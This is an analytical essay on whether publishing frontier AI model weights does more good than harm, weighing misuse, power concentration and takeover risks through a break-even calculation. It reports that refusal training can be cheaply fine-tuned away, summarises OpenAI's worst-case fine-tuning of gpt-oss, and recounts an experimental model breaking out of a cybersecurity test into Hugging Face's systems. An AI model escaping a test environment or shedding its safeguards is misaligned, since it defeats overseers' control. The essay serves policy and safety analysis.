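# When releasing the weights of frontier AI models does more good than harm: the probabilities that change the answer

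## What an open-weight release is and what is at stake

An open-weight release makes a trained AI model's weights available for anyone to download. The weights are the learned numbers, billions in a large model, that determine how the model responds to what a user types. Finding good values for them is the expensive part of making a model. For leading models it costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped produce. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own or rented computers and train it further for their own purposes.

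The usual alternative to releasing the weights is controlled access, in which the developer keeps them private and lets people use the model through a service it can monitor and withdraw. The choice between the two matters most for frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability of their time. For a model too weak to be dangerous, Bengio and colleagues think the benefits of openness may well outweigh the added risk, though they note that this depends on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate.

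### The options between closed and open

Developers have more than two options for releasing a model, and the table follows the scale that Bengio and colleagues use. In the table, an API is a channel through which other people's software sends requests to a model, and fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a particular use.

| Option | What outsiders can do | Example | Can the developer withdraw access? |
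|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Google's Flamingo | There is none to withdraw |
| Hosted access | Use the model inside one application | Midjourney v7 | Yes |
| API access | Build the model into their own software | Anthropic's Claude 4 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Adapt the model as well, on the developer's terms | OpenAI's GPT-5 | Yes |
| Open weights | Download, run and alter the model | Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 | No |
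| Weights, data and code under a restrictive licence | Also study how the developer trained it | BigScience's BLOOM | No |
| Fully open | The same, with no limits on use | | No |

For catastrophic risk, the important distinction is between letting people fine-tune a model through an API and letting them download its weights. Releases with downloadable weights differ in how much they reveal about how the model was made, which matters a good deal to science but less to safety. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary* that the weights are what someone needs to repurpose a model, whether or not the training data is released too. The more familiar term "open source" fits badly because most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code, and some attach licence terms that open-source software would not normally carry.

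Licence terms are a weak form of control. Meta's licence forbade military use of its Llama models, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military researchers used them anyway.

A developer can also stage the release, giving the model to progressively larger groups and checking for problems at each step before publishing the weights. Özcan and colleagues advocate a similar general rule, in which the degree of openness depends on demonstrated safety. Staging gives the developer more information before the weights are published, but publishing them is still irreversible.

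### Why a release is irreversible and its safeguards removable

Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers post code and models, can take a model down, which stops many casual users from finding it. But copies that people have already saved remain, and anyone who has one can upload it elsewhere. A developer can fix a fault in a model that runs on its own servers, but once the weights are released, it can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from the fact that publication ends the developer's control, so governments have to look for leverage elsewhere.

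A developer that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but publication can't be undone. Waiting is therefore useful whenever people might learn more about what the model can do in the meantime. It is less useful if another developer is about to publish an equally capable model. Waiting also means that everyone who would have put the weights to good use has to go without them for longer.

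The irreversibility of release makes misuse more worrying, but it also provides a check on power, a benefit that people discussing safety tend to overlook. A hospital or newspaper that runs a downloaded model need not worry that the developer will change the terms, or that a government will pressure the developer to cut off access.

Removable safeguards are a separate problem. A developer that controls access to a model has roughly three kinds of protection: it trains the model to refuse harmful requests, filters inputs and outputs, and monitors accounts so it can close suspicious ones. The filters and monitoring run on the developer's computers, so someone running a private copy can do without them. The trained refusals come with the weights, but further training can undo them, with what Özcan and colleagues describe as minimal cost and effort. A well-meaning user can even weaken the refusals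 without noticing while fine-tuning the model for a harmless purpose.

Removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it, is a more lasting safeguard. Bengio and colleagues report that this can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may somewhat weaken useful abilities.

Controlled access is not fully secure either. Attackers still get past the safeguards of closed models at a high rate, according to the same survey, and thieves might steal the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers. An open-weight model's protections are still easier to defeat, because people can remove them at leisure, but the difference is smaller than the words "closed" and "open" suggest.

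### Two fears and a third risk

One fear is that wide access will let someone kill a great many people. The main worry is biological weapons, followed by attacks on the computer systems that societies depend on. In 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop a biological weapon. If an open-weight model can give that kind of help, anyone can use it without the safeguards with a little effort.

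Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of an open-weight model, but they warn against treating this as evidence of safety. They are right about future models, since a clean record with weaker systems is little evidence that stronger ones are safe. But it is some evidence about the weaker systems, and risk estimates should take it into account.

The opposite fear is that closed control will leave advanced AI to a few firms or governments. The concern is power concentration, in which a small group gains lasting, largely unchecked control over a country or the world. Public argument often confuses this with ordinary complaints about competition. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, for example, has called the leading closed laboratories a duopoly in revenue and accused them of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source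 rivals. High prices and limited choice are real harms, but a further argument is needed to show that a duopoly would lead to unchecked rule.

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, questioned leaving the most powerful AI systems in the hands of a few companies in an interview with Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. He also doubted that restricting American developers would keep comparable models from malicious people elsewhere.

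Governments could also concentrate power. *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026) lists as a primary concern that an authoritarian state could build the strongest AI and use it for permanent military superiority or repression at home. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a developer of closed models, considers it irrelevant whether such a state publishes its weights. That seems correct about the state's own models, but it doesn't settle whether weights published by others would help everyone else counter the state's power. The case for release as a protection against tyranny depends heavily on that question.

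A third risk is AI takeover, also called loss of control, in which AI systems gain control that humans cannot win back. Release could make takeover more likely because many more people would run and alter capable models without oversight. If a released model turned out to have a dangerous flaw, such as an ability to evade monitoring, systems built on it would inherit the flaw, and no one could recall the model. Release could also make takeover less likely, because outside researchers can examine a downloaded model far more closely than one behind an API and may catch faults that its developer missed.

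An incident from the summer of 2026 shows why it is hard to tell whether releasing weights does more good than harm. Hall recounts that an experimental OpenAI model, whose weights were private, broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but their safety restrictions made them refuse to analyse some of the malicious code. It then turned to a Chinese open-weight model, which helped with the clean-up. An attacker would have benefited just as much from a model that did not refuse, and a single case cannot show which effect is larger.

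### Why the question is live in December 2026

The strongest open-weight models now come from China. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among them. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, they trail the best closed models by about four months on general capability and six to seven months on cyber tasks. In July 2026, US officials considered restricting these open-weight models.

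The trigger was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which came close to American performance at a lower price. Unnamed sources in Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described a revived push for what would amount to a ban. Parts of the administration had tried in 2025, by several routes:

- The Commerce Department considered putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which cuts off American dealings with a foreign organisation unless the government grants a licence.
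- Security agencies considered an official warning against the models.
- The White House considered an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
- Commerce also drafted rules under its powers over supply chains.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four. Some of those officials had left by July 2026, but the administration had other reasons for caution. In June it held off blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to avoid friction with Beijing, although an interagency panel had approved the step (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*).

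The government's next moves were narrower than a ban. Within the week, officials were defending open-weight models in general while accusing Moonshot of covertly copying an Anthropic model by distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for such conduct, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Many technology companies signed a letter defending open weights, and Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban. In August the White House settled on a voluntary framework for testing models before release. The framework expressly exempts open models once they are released, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) described policy on Chinese open models as far from resolved.

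In November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely, which the Select Committee on the CCP welcomed in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The rule can affect the training of future models, but not the copies of Kimi K3 already on people's computers. Uko (2026) reports in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that an outright ban might be nearly impossible to enforce for the same reason.

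The supply of open models could also shrink if China restricted their release. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two.

### Why no single probability settles it

No single probability of catastrophic misuse separates the releases that are right from those that are wrong, because people who agree on every probability can still disagree about how bad each outcome would be. Suppose, using invented figures, that over ten years a release would add a 1 in 1,000 chance of a misuse catastrophe, remove a 1 in 2,000 chance of lasting power concentration, and have no other effects. Someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad should oppose the release, while someone who thinks lasting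 concentration is three times as bad should favour it. If lasting concentration is exactly twice as bad, the two effects cancel.

Suppose the person who favours release also thinks it would raise the chance of an AI takeover by 1 in 2,000, and considers a takeover as bad as a lasting concentration of power. On that person's estimates, release would now do more harm than good. If release would instead lower the chance of takeover by the same amount, the case for it gets stronger. If a comparable open model will appear within months whatever this developer does, the release changes all of these probabilities by less, and its ordinary benefits, such as savings, privacy and scientific use, count for relatively more.

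A calculation can find the boundary where release and controlled access are equally good. Each point on it is a combination of estimates, and release is better on one side and worse on the other. Where a model falls depends on how capable it is, what else is available, and how bad one thinks each catastrophe would be. Some models will be so far from the boundary that no reasonable estimate would move them across it, so the uncertainty hardly matters for them.

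Bengio and colleagues describe one approach to judging a release, which is to estimate its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already create. They call this complex in practice and warn that small additions can accumulate, which limits the usefulness of a boundary for a single release. Ten developers in turn might each judge correctly that their own model adds little risk, and the total could still rise to a level that none of them would have accepted in one step.

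## Setting up the break-even calculation

The usual way to weigh uncertain outcomes is by expected value: multiply the probability of each outcome by how good or bad it would be, then add up the results. Professional risk analysts often use the word "risk" for exactly this product of probability and harm, as *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* explains. By this standard, releasing a model's weights is better than keeping them under controlled access when

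> B + ΔC × (loss from concentration) > ΔM × (loss from misuse) + ΔA × (loss from takeover)

On the left, B stands for the ordinary benefits of release, and ΔC is how much release lowers the probability of lasting power concentration. On the right, ΔM is how much release raises the probability of a misuse catastrophe, and ΔA is the change in the probability of AI takeover, which is negative if release makes takeover less likely. Every term compares publishing the weights with withholding them over the same period, which is ten years in the examples below.

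Each effect of a release should be counted in only one term. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) sorts the benefits of open weights into transparency and oversight, AI research, wider adoption and innovation, and benefit-sharing and diffusion of power. Some of these benefits belong in ΔA or ΔC instead of B. If outside scrutiny catches a fault that would have led to a takeover, that benefit is already counted in ΔA. If spreading power prevents its lasting concentration, that benefit is already counted in ΔC. ΔM is also a net figure, so it should fall if defenders use the released model to stop attacks.

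The losses also need to refer to definite events. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act count a risk as catastrophic if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. A pandemic that killed ten million people would also qualify. Someone who thinks lasting concentration is ten times as bad as that pandemic, and who counts only deaths, should think it two million times as bad as an attack that kills 50. So two people can give very different loss ratios just because they define "catastrophe" differently. In the examples here, a misuse catastrophe kills around a million people or more, or does comparable damage.

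### Solving for the break-even point

The inequality is easier to use with one misuse catastrophe as the unit of loss. Let R be the loss ratio, the number of times worse lasting concentration is than a misuse catastrophe, and let T be the same figure for a takeover. With B in the same unit, the two sides are equal when

> ΔM = B + R × ΔC − T × ΔA

When the ordinary benefits and the effect on takeover are small enough to leave out, release is better if the misuse risk it adds, ΔM, is less than R × ΔC, or equivalently if ΔM/ΔC is less than the loss ratio, R. It is worse if ΔM is greater than R × ΔC.

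In an illustrative case with invented figures, closed control carries a 10% chance of lasting power concentration, and releasing a particular model would remove a twentieth of that chance, so ΔC is 0.5 percentage points. At a loss ratio of 1, release is better if it adds less than 0.5 points to the probability of a misuse catastrophe. At a loss ratio of 10, the break-even point is 5 points, so anyone who accepts that ratio and those probabilities should favor release even if it adds almost a 1 in 20 chance of mass death.

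Of the other terms, the risk of takeover can move the break-even point much further than B, the ordinary benefits of release. If a misuse catastrophe would cost the equivalent of $10 trillion and the ordinary benefits are worth $10 billion, B raises the break-even point by only 0.1 points. Now suppose takeover would be 20 times as bad as a misuse catastrophe, and release raises its probability by 0.1 points. The break-even point then drops by 2 points. At a loss ratio of 10 it is still about 3 points, but at a ratio of 1 it falls below zero, so release is worse even if it adds no misuse risk. If release instead lowers the probability of takeover by 0.1 points, the break-even point rises by 2 points.

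Even the two-term version multiplies three guesses: the chance of concentration under closed control, the share of that chance that release removes, and the loss ratio. If each guess could be three times too high or too low, the highest possible break-even point is 729 times the lowest. With inputs this uncertain, the calculation is mostly useful for finding which guess would have to be wrong, and by how much, to change the verdict.

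### Errors that reverse the verdict

The calculation should compare how much release changes the probability of each catastrophe, but people often compare the probabilities themselves. Someone might put concentration at 10% and a misuse catastrophe at 2%, and favour release because concentration is more likely. But if release lowers the 10% by 0.5 percentage points and doubles the 2%, it adds four times as much probability of misuse as it removes of concentration. Release is then worthwhile only if the loss ratio is above 4, meaning that concentration would be more than four times as bad as the misuse catastrophe. Someone is making this error if they rely on a probability that would be the same whether or not the developer published the weights.

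A subtler version of this error uses the wrong baseline. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate the harm from misuse by subtracting the harm expected without AI from the harm expected with it. They then multiply by a factor for how the developer provides the model, which is 1 for a public API and can be higher for open weights. If the factor for open weights were 3, release would add twice the harm that API access causes. Using the full factor of 3 would compare release with having no AI instead of with API access. Baselines vary widely in practice, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticises AI companies for applying marginal risk inconsistently. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, surveyed seven kinds of misuse and found that in most cases past studies had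 not clearly assessed what open models added.

It is easy to confuse annual probabilities with probabilities for a whole period because both look like plain percentages. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a compilation of engineering standards, gives the American reliability target for bridges both ways. The target is roughly a 1 in 4,300 chance of failure over a 75-year life, or about 1 in 320,000 a year. In the illustrative case, an added misuse risk of 0.1 points over the whole period is well below the break-even point of 0.5. But a risk of 0.1 points a year for ten years adds up to just under 1 point, which reverses the conclusion. Confusing the two makes the result wrong by a factor of about the number of years in the period.

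### When release only brings a harm forward

If release adds an annual probability δ of catastrophe, and an equally capable open model would have appeared τ years later anyway, release adds about δτ to the total probability, because after τ years the risk is the same either way. Multiplying the annual risk by ten assumes that nobody else would have published a comparable model within ten years, when usually somebody would have.

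Epoch AI's estimates of the lag suggest that τ is well under a year for a model at the closed frontier. *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the lag at about six months, and Casper (2025) puts it at "a few months" in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*. For a model that only matches the best open models, τ could be close to zero.

Suppose release adds 0.4 points of misuse risk a year. Over ten years that comes to about 4 points, far above the break-even point of 0.5 at a loss ratio of 1. If a substitute is due in six months, the added risk falls to 0.2 points, but the benefit shrinks too. If the 0.5-point reduction in concentration also assumed ten years without a substitute, half a year of it is worth only 0.025 points, so release still does more harm than good. The ratio of ΔM to ΔC is 8 with or without the substitute. When both effects build up steadily and last equally long, a substitute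 makes the decision matter less without changing which option is better. Comparing the reduced risk of 0.2 points with the original break-even point of 0.5 would wrongly favor release, and an advocate on either side can bias the result in the same way by discounting only the other side's term.

There are good reasons to expect the two terms to shrink by different amounts. The relevant δ covers the τ years when only the release makes the capability available, and it may be unusually high if defenders need that time to prepare. Concentration could also depend on whether one group gets a decisive lead during a short period, in which case six months of wider access could have a permanent effect. τ also differs between actors. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that a state agency might steal a closed model or copy it through its outputs, while small defenders and casual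 criminals often can't.

Commey assumes that a substitute arrives at random, at a constant rate of λ per year, so the average wait is 1/λ years. With an annual discount rate of ρ, Commey's formulas imply that release adds 1/(λ + ρ) years of discounted access. Without discounting, this equals the average wait, and the added risk is again δτ. The average can be much longer than the typical wait. Suppose there is an 80% chance of a substitute in six months and a 20% chance that none appears for ten years, perhaps because China stops its companies from publishing weights. The average is then 2.4 years, nearly five times the most likely wait.

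### Linked risks and lopsided estimates

The inequality adds up the catastrophes as if they were independent, but one might cause another. A government might respond to a mass attack with emergency powers that it never gives up. If a misuse catastrophe had a 20% chance of ending that way, each point of ΔM would take 0.2 points off ΔC. This link matters more to people who think concentration is much worse than misuse. In the illustrative case, it would lower the break-even point from 5 points to 1.7 at a loss ratio of 10, but only from 0.5 to 0.42 at a ratio of 1.

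Inputs can also be linked through a shared unknown, such as how powerful AI will become. Suppose there are two equally likely futures. In one, concentration has a 19% chance and release removes a hundredth of it; in the other, concentration has a 1% chance and release removes nine hundredths of it. The averages are 10% and a twentieth, as in the illustrative case, and multiplying them gives a reduction of 0.5 percentage points. The correct figure is 0.14, because release removes a smaller share of the risk in the future where the risk is higher. Calculating the reduction in each future first, and then averaging, avoids this error.

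Using medians can also give the wrong answer, because an expected value needs the mean, which for rare disasters can be far above the median. If there is a 90% chance that release adds 0.1 points of misuse risk and a 10% chance that it adds 10, the median is 0.1 but the mean is 1.09. At a loss ratio of 1, using the median in the illustrative case favors release, while using the mean favors withholding the weights. Uncertainty about how bad a catastrophe would be is just as skewed. If someone's uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that might be off by a large factor, and their 90% range runs from a tenth of the median to ten times it, the mean is 2.7 times the median. If the range runs from a hundredth to a hundred times, the mean is 50 times the median. A panel's median forecast, the figure that surveys most often publish, is therefore a poor input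 for ΔM, ΔC or ΔA, although one or two extreme answers can dominate the mean.

### Objections to using expected value

One objection is that a large enough loss can outweigh everything else in the calculation. Suppose someone judges a lasting concentration of power to be a million times as bad as a misuse catastrophe, because it might be permanent. Reducing its probability by one in a million would then justify a release that was almost certain to cause mass death. If the vast loss is a takeover, the same reasoning can rule out any release. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and many regard it as a reason to ignore very small probabilities.

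*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) replies that avoiding fanaticism has worse consequences, including rankings that depend on remote events the choice can't affect, such as those in ancient Egypt. In a simpler case from the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the argument, people who reject fanaticism must sometimes give up a chance of something enormously valuable for a very slightly higher chance of something almost worthless, unless they let their rankings depend on the scale of the stakes. Ignoring small changes would also mean ignoring how they add up over many releases.

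Wilkinson's reply seems right about what to do with a tiny probability once you have one, but it doesn't make the number trustworthy. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a one-in-a-million rise in takeover risk from a one-in-a-million fall, so we should have very little confidence in a verdict that rests on such a figure. The changes in the illustrative case are thousands of times larger.

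Irreversibility is a more practical worry. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) write in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that release has no "undo" function. An expected-value calculation can account for this if it includes waiting as an option. Suppose a release has an 80% chance of doing good equivalent to preventing 1 point of misuse risk, and a 20% chance of doing harm equivalent to 3 points. Its expected value is 0.2, so releasing is better than never releasing. But if six months of testing would show which case is true, and 70% of the good would still be available, waiting is worth 0.56. If only 20% would still be available, waiting is worth 0.16 and the developer should release now.

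Closed control can also do damage that is hard or impossible to undo, such as a lasting concentration of power. Commey's model of four release policies includes a one-time penalty for irreversible losses, which can also apply under controlled access, for example if a government captures the provider. Applying such a penalty only to release would assume part of the answer.

The third complaint is that the victims of an AI-assisted attack would never have agreed to bear the risk so that others could download a model. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, observes that risks to a whole society tend to fall on people who did not choose them. Consent matters morally, but people who ended up under unchecked rule would not have agreed to that either. If both losses get the same extra weight for lack of consent, that weight cancels out of the two-term test. Giving the extra weight only to misuse requires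 a further argument, such as that a developer is more responsible for harm its release makes possible than for harm it fails to prevent.

Someone who accepts that argument can still use the inequality, with a margin of safety. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, used such a margin for dangerous chemical sites in its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which it has since withdrawn. Operators had to adopt a safety measure unless its cost was grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The threshold ratio of cost to benefit started at 1 and rose with the level of risk, to a suggested maximum of 10. If withholding weights is the safety measure, the sacrifice is whatever good the release would have done. A factor of 10 then cuts the break-even point in the illustrative case from 5 points to 0.5 at the higher loss ratio. The guidance gives less support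 for counting large accidents as worse than their death toll. In it, HSE reported research that questioned this extra weighting, and preferred to use the expected number of deaths.

### Caps and precautionary rules

Some people would rather set a limit on ΔM that no benefit can override. A release would then have to stay below that limit and also satisfy the inequality. Other industries have such limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites the American aviation rule that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* classes an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

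Over ten years, 1 in 5,000 a year adds up to about 0.2 percentage points. With that cap in the illustrative case, raising the loss ratio from 1 to 10 makes no difference, because the cap is already stricter than either break-even point. It would be far stricter if it were adjusted for the number of deaths. HSE's chemical-site guidance assumed that the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the death toll, and extending that to a million deaths gives 1 in 100 million a year. Present methods couldn't show that a frontier model meets such a limit. HSE also warns that its criteria apply directly only to major industrial installations. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, OECD.AI's account of discussions at the AI Action Summit, reports that participants had similar doubts about copying nuclear and aviation limits.

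*Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* argues for strict caps anyway, on the grounds that many people accept chances of human extinction far above those that regulators allow for a single death. It also denies that humanity faces any looming threat that only superintelligence could save it from. The case for a cap depends heavily on that second claim, because a cap is attractive when refusing is safe, as it usually is when a regulator turns down a new chemical plant. The two sides disagree about whether withholding weights is safe. In the illustrative case, the chance of lasting concentration is 10% without the release and 9.5% with it, so any serious cap on concentration would rule out both options. The developer would then be back to comparing expected losses. People who doubt that release does much to prevent concentration can adopt a cap on misuse without this difficulty.

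Few numerical caps on risk exist for AI. The EU's Code of Practice calls for signatories to set "clear and measurable thresholds" of acceptable risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that existing thresholds are largely qualitative and rely on phrases such as "meaningful uplift". In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend that companies use risk limits to help set capability limits, then rely mainly on the capability limits because risk is so hard to estimate reliably.

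A precautionary rule goes further where the evidence is poor. When the likelihood of a harm is highly uncertain, HSE by convention assumes that it will happen and concentrates on the consequences. A developer that applies this convention only to misuse can never release a model that might enable a catastrophe. The table shows how much misuse risk each rule would allow in the illustrative case, excluding ordinary benefits and takeover.

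| Rule | Most misuse risk allowed over ten years, loss ratio 1 | The same, loss ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.5 points | 5 points |
| Expected value with a safety factor of 10 | 0.05 points | 0.5 points |
| Expected value with a cap of 1 in 5,000 a year | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| Precaution about misuse only | None | None |

The last rule is hard to defend because the likelihood of lasting power concentration is at least as uncertain as that of misuse. A developer that assumed the worst about both would have to rule out both releasing the weights and withholding them. A temporary version of the rule is easier to defend. Seger and colleagues argue that some highly capable models will be too risky to release "at least initially", but may become safe to release later as society gets better at coping with them. This policy works best when a few months of testing could change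 the estimate of ΔM enough to justify the delay.

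## Working out what one release changes

The effect of withholding a model's weights depends on what other developers do. They might publish nothing comparable for years, or a competitor might release a comparable model in six months. If the decision is about a general rule, the alternative to release is a world where no developer publishes weights at that level of capability.

### Choosing the comparison

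This example uses invented figures close to those in the earlier illustrative case. A released model adds 0.1 points of misuse risk for each year it is the only open model of its ability. If it stayed the only one for ten years, it would add about 1 point of misuse risk and remove 0.5 points from the chance of lasting power concentration, compared with ten years without any such model. Release would then be worthwhile only at a loss ratio above 2.

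If a competitor will publish an equally capable model in six months, the added misuse risk falls to 0.05 points. If the protection against concentration shrank in proportion, the verdict would stay the same. But if a fifth of that protection depends on the first six months, because a few firms would otherwise use their lead to entrench themselves, ΔC is 0.1 points and release is better at any loss ratio above 0.5. At a loss ratio of 1, release becomes better once more than a tenth of the protection falls within those six months. Misuse that came mostly in those months would count against release.

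A rule that lets every developer publish weights also covers later, stronger models. Misuse risk might grow with each generation, while the protection against concentration might level off once people have a decent open alternative. Suppose that, compared with a rule that lets no developer publish, this rule adds 6 points of misuse risk in total and removes 2 points of concentration risk.

| Release compared with | Misuse risk added | Concentration risk removed | Release is better at a loss ratio above |
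|---|---|---|---|
| No comparable open model for ten years | 1 point | 0.5 points | 2 |
| A competitor's release in six months | 0.05 points | 0.1 points | 0.5 |
| A general policy of closure | 6 points | 2 points | 3 |

On these figures, someone with a loss ratio of 1 should publish the model and also vote for a law that bans everyone from publishing such models. These choices are consistent because the decision to publish covers only one release, while the law would cover all of them.

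The right comparison depends on who is deciding. A developer controls its own release and may influence a few others by example, so it needs to forecast what competitors will do. A legislature controls more, but only within its borders. Opponents of release who blame one model for a decade of misuse assume that no substitute would be available for those ten years. Supporters also ignore substitutes when they credit a model with breaking a monopoly that another open model has already broken.

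### The marginal-risk framework

The usual method for estimating what a release adds comes from Kapoor and colleagues, who adapted it from threat modelling in computer security. It has six steps, which an assessor repeats for each kind of misuse:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
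4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps by using open models themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

An open model might give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but if a web search gives the same information, the model's accuracy is not evidence of added risk.

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases in full. They found considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, because open image models let non-experts make such images easily and nobody can withdraw the models once they are released. They found low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the models too.

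The second finding is out of date. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated such searches with open models, and they assumed that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. By September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) had reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai could build complete working exploits on its own. Defenders also have that model, so the marginal risk could still be low, but the 2024 estimate is no longer evidence that it is. Because Kapoor and colleagues stated their assumption, readers can easily see what needs rechecking.

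The framework can use different baselines, including release through an API, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe. They also acknowledge that the framework can't determine whether a model should be released, because it doesn't compare benefits with risks or include what is lost by withholding the model. It provides evidence only about the ΔM term in the inequality.

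### Small additions that accumulate

Bengio and colleagues raise the main objection to the marginal approach, which is that small additions accumulate. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues share this concern in the OpenAI study *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

This objection is strong against releasing a model merely because it adds little risk, but weaker against the break-even test, which also takes into account what the release achieves. If each release in a series does more good than harm compared with the situation just before it, the whole series does too, because the gains and losses add up. The test becomes unreliable when developers round small risks down to zero. If ten releases each add 0.04 points of risk and every developer ignores its own share, their calculations leave out 0.4 points in total but still count all the benefits.

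The adding-up argument fails when each developer assumes the others will release anyway. Suppose five companies are about to publish equally capable models in the same month. Each can truthfully say that its own release adds almost no risk, because the other four will publish regardless, yet together they add all of it. The companies would need an agreement or a law to prevent this, since more careful estimates wouldn't help.

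Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk. A related remedy is to fix the baseline at a date, so that a developer in 2027 compares its model with the open models of 2025 rather than last month's. Both remedies stop the drift, but they can also block a release when thousands of people already have a similarly dangerous model. Withholding the new model then gives up its benefits and prevents very little harm. So a fixed baseline suits a government, or a group of developers agreeing on a common limit, better than one company deciding alone.

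A release can also speed up the next one if other developers build on the published weights. The first release's ΔM should then include some of the risk from later models.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure their marginal risk directly. Developers of open models had usually reported how often a model refused harmful requests, which is of little use when anyone can remove the refusals. Wallace and colleagues instead considered an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

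They trained the larger of the two models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests brought refusals close to zero without damaging its general ability. To make it as dangerous as possible in biology, they trained it on specialist material and on using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they used 264 hacking puzzles, mostly from competitions.

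The biology scores rose substantially, mainly because the model stopped refusing and could browse. But it still scored lower than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on every in-house test except one, where it led by a point. On four outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 on average and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1, an open model. It was generally the strongest open model, usually by a small margin, but it was clearly ahead of DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work.

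The cybersecurity training barely helped. The trained model scored below o3 throughout, and neither could complete a simulated network attack without hints. Most of the trained model's failures were lapses in general competence, such as managing time badly or giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching code in private might be able to make that many attempts, but so many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

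OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk threshold, which in biology means meaningfully helping novices to create known threats. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss added little risk, and their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

A test like this can give a rough upper limit on what attackers could make the model do. If a leading developer can't push its own model past a threshold with its best methods, a less capable attacker probably can't do so soon. The limit may not last, because the weights stay available while training methods and tools improve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that restoring the biology material OpenAI had filtered out might have raised the scores.

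OpenAI didn't give the open rivals the malicious training it gave gpt-oss, so the comparison with them probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already download. The comparison with o3 may understate how much gpt-oss helps attackers. In the biology tests, OpenAI used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to represent the most an attacker might extract from it. Ordinary users of o3 face refusals, and OpenAI can cut them off. An open model can therefore score below o3 and still give attackers help they couldn't get from the public version.

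A bigger limitation is that benchmark points don't measure probabilities. A lead of 3 to 5 points might barely change ΔM, or might change it a good deal if the model is close to being useful to a novice. OpenAI was already treating another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so that level was not far off.

The three competing open models in the test were all Chinese, so OpenAI's argument that it was adding little depended on what Chinese companies had already released. Once released, gpt-oss became part of the baseline for the next developer.

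### How far open models trail closed ones

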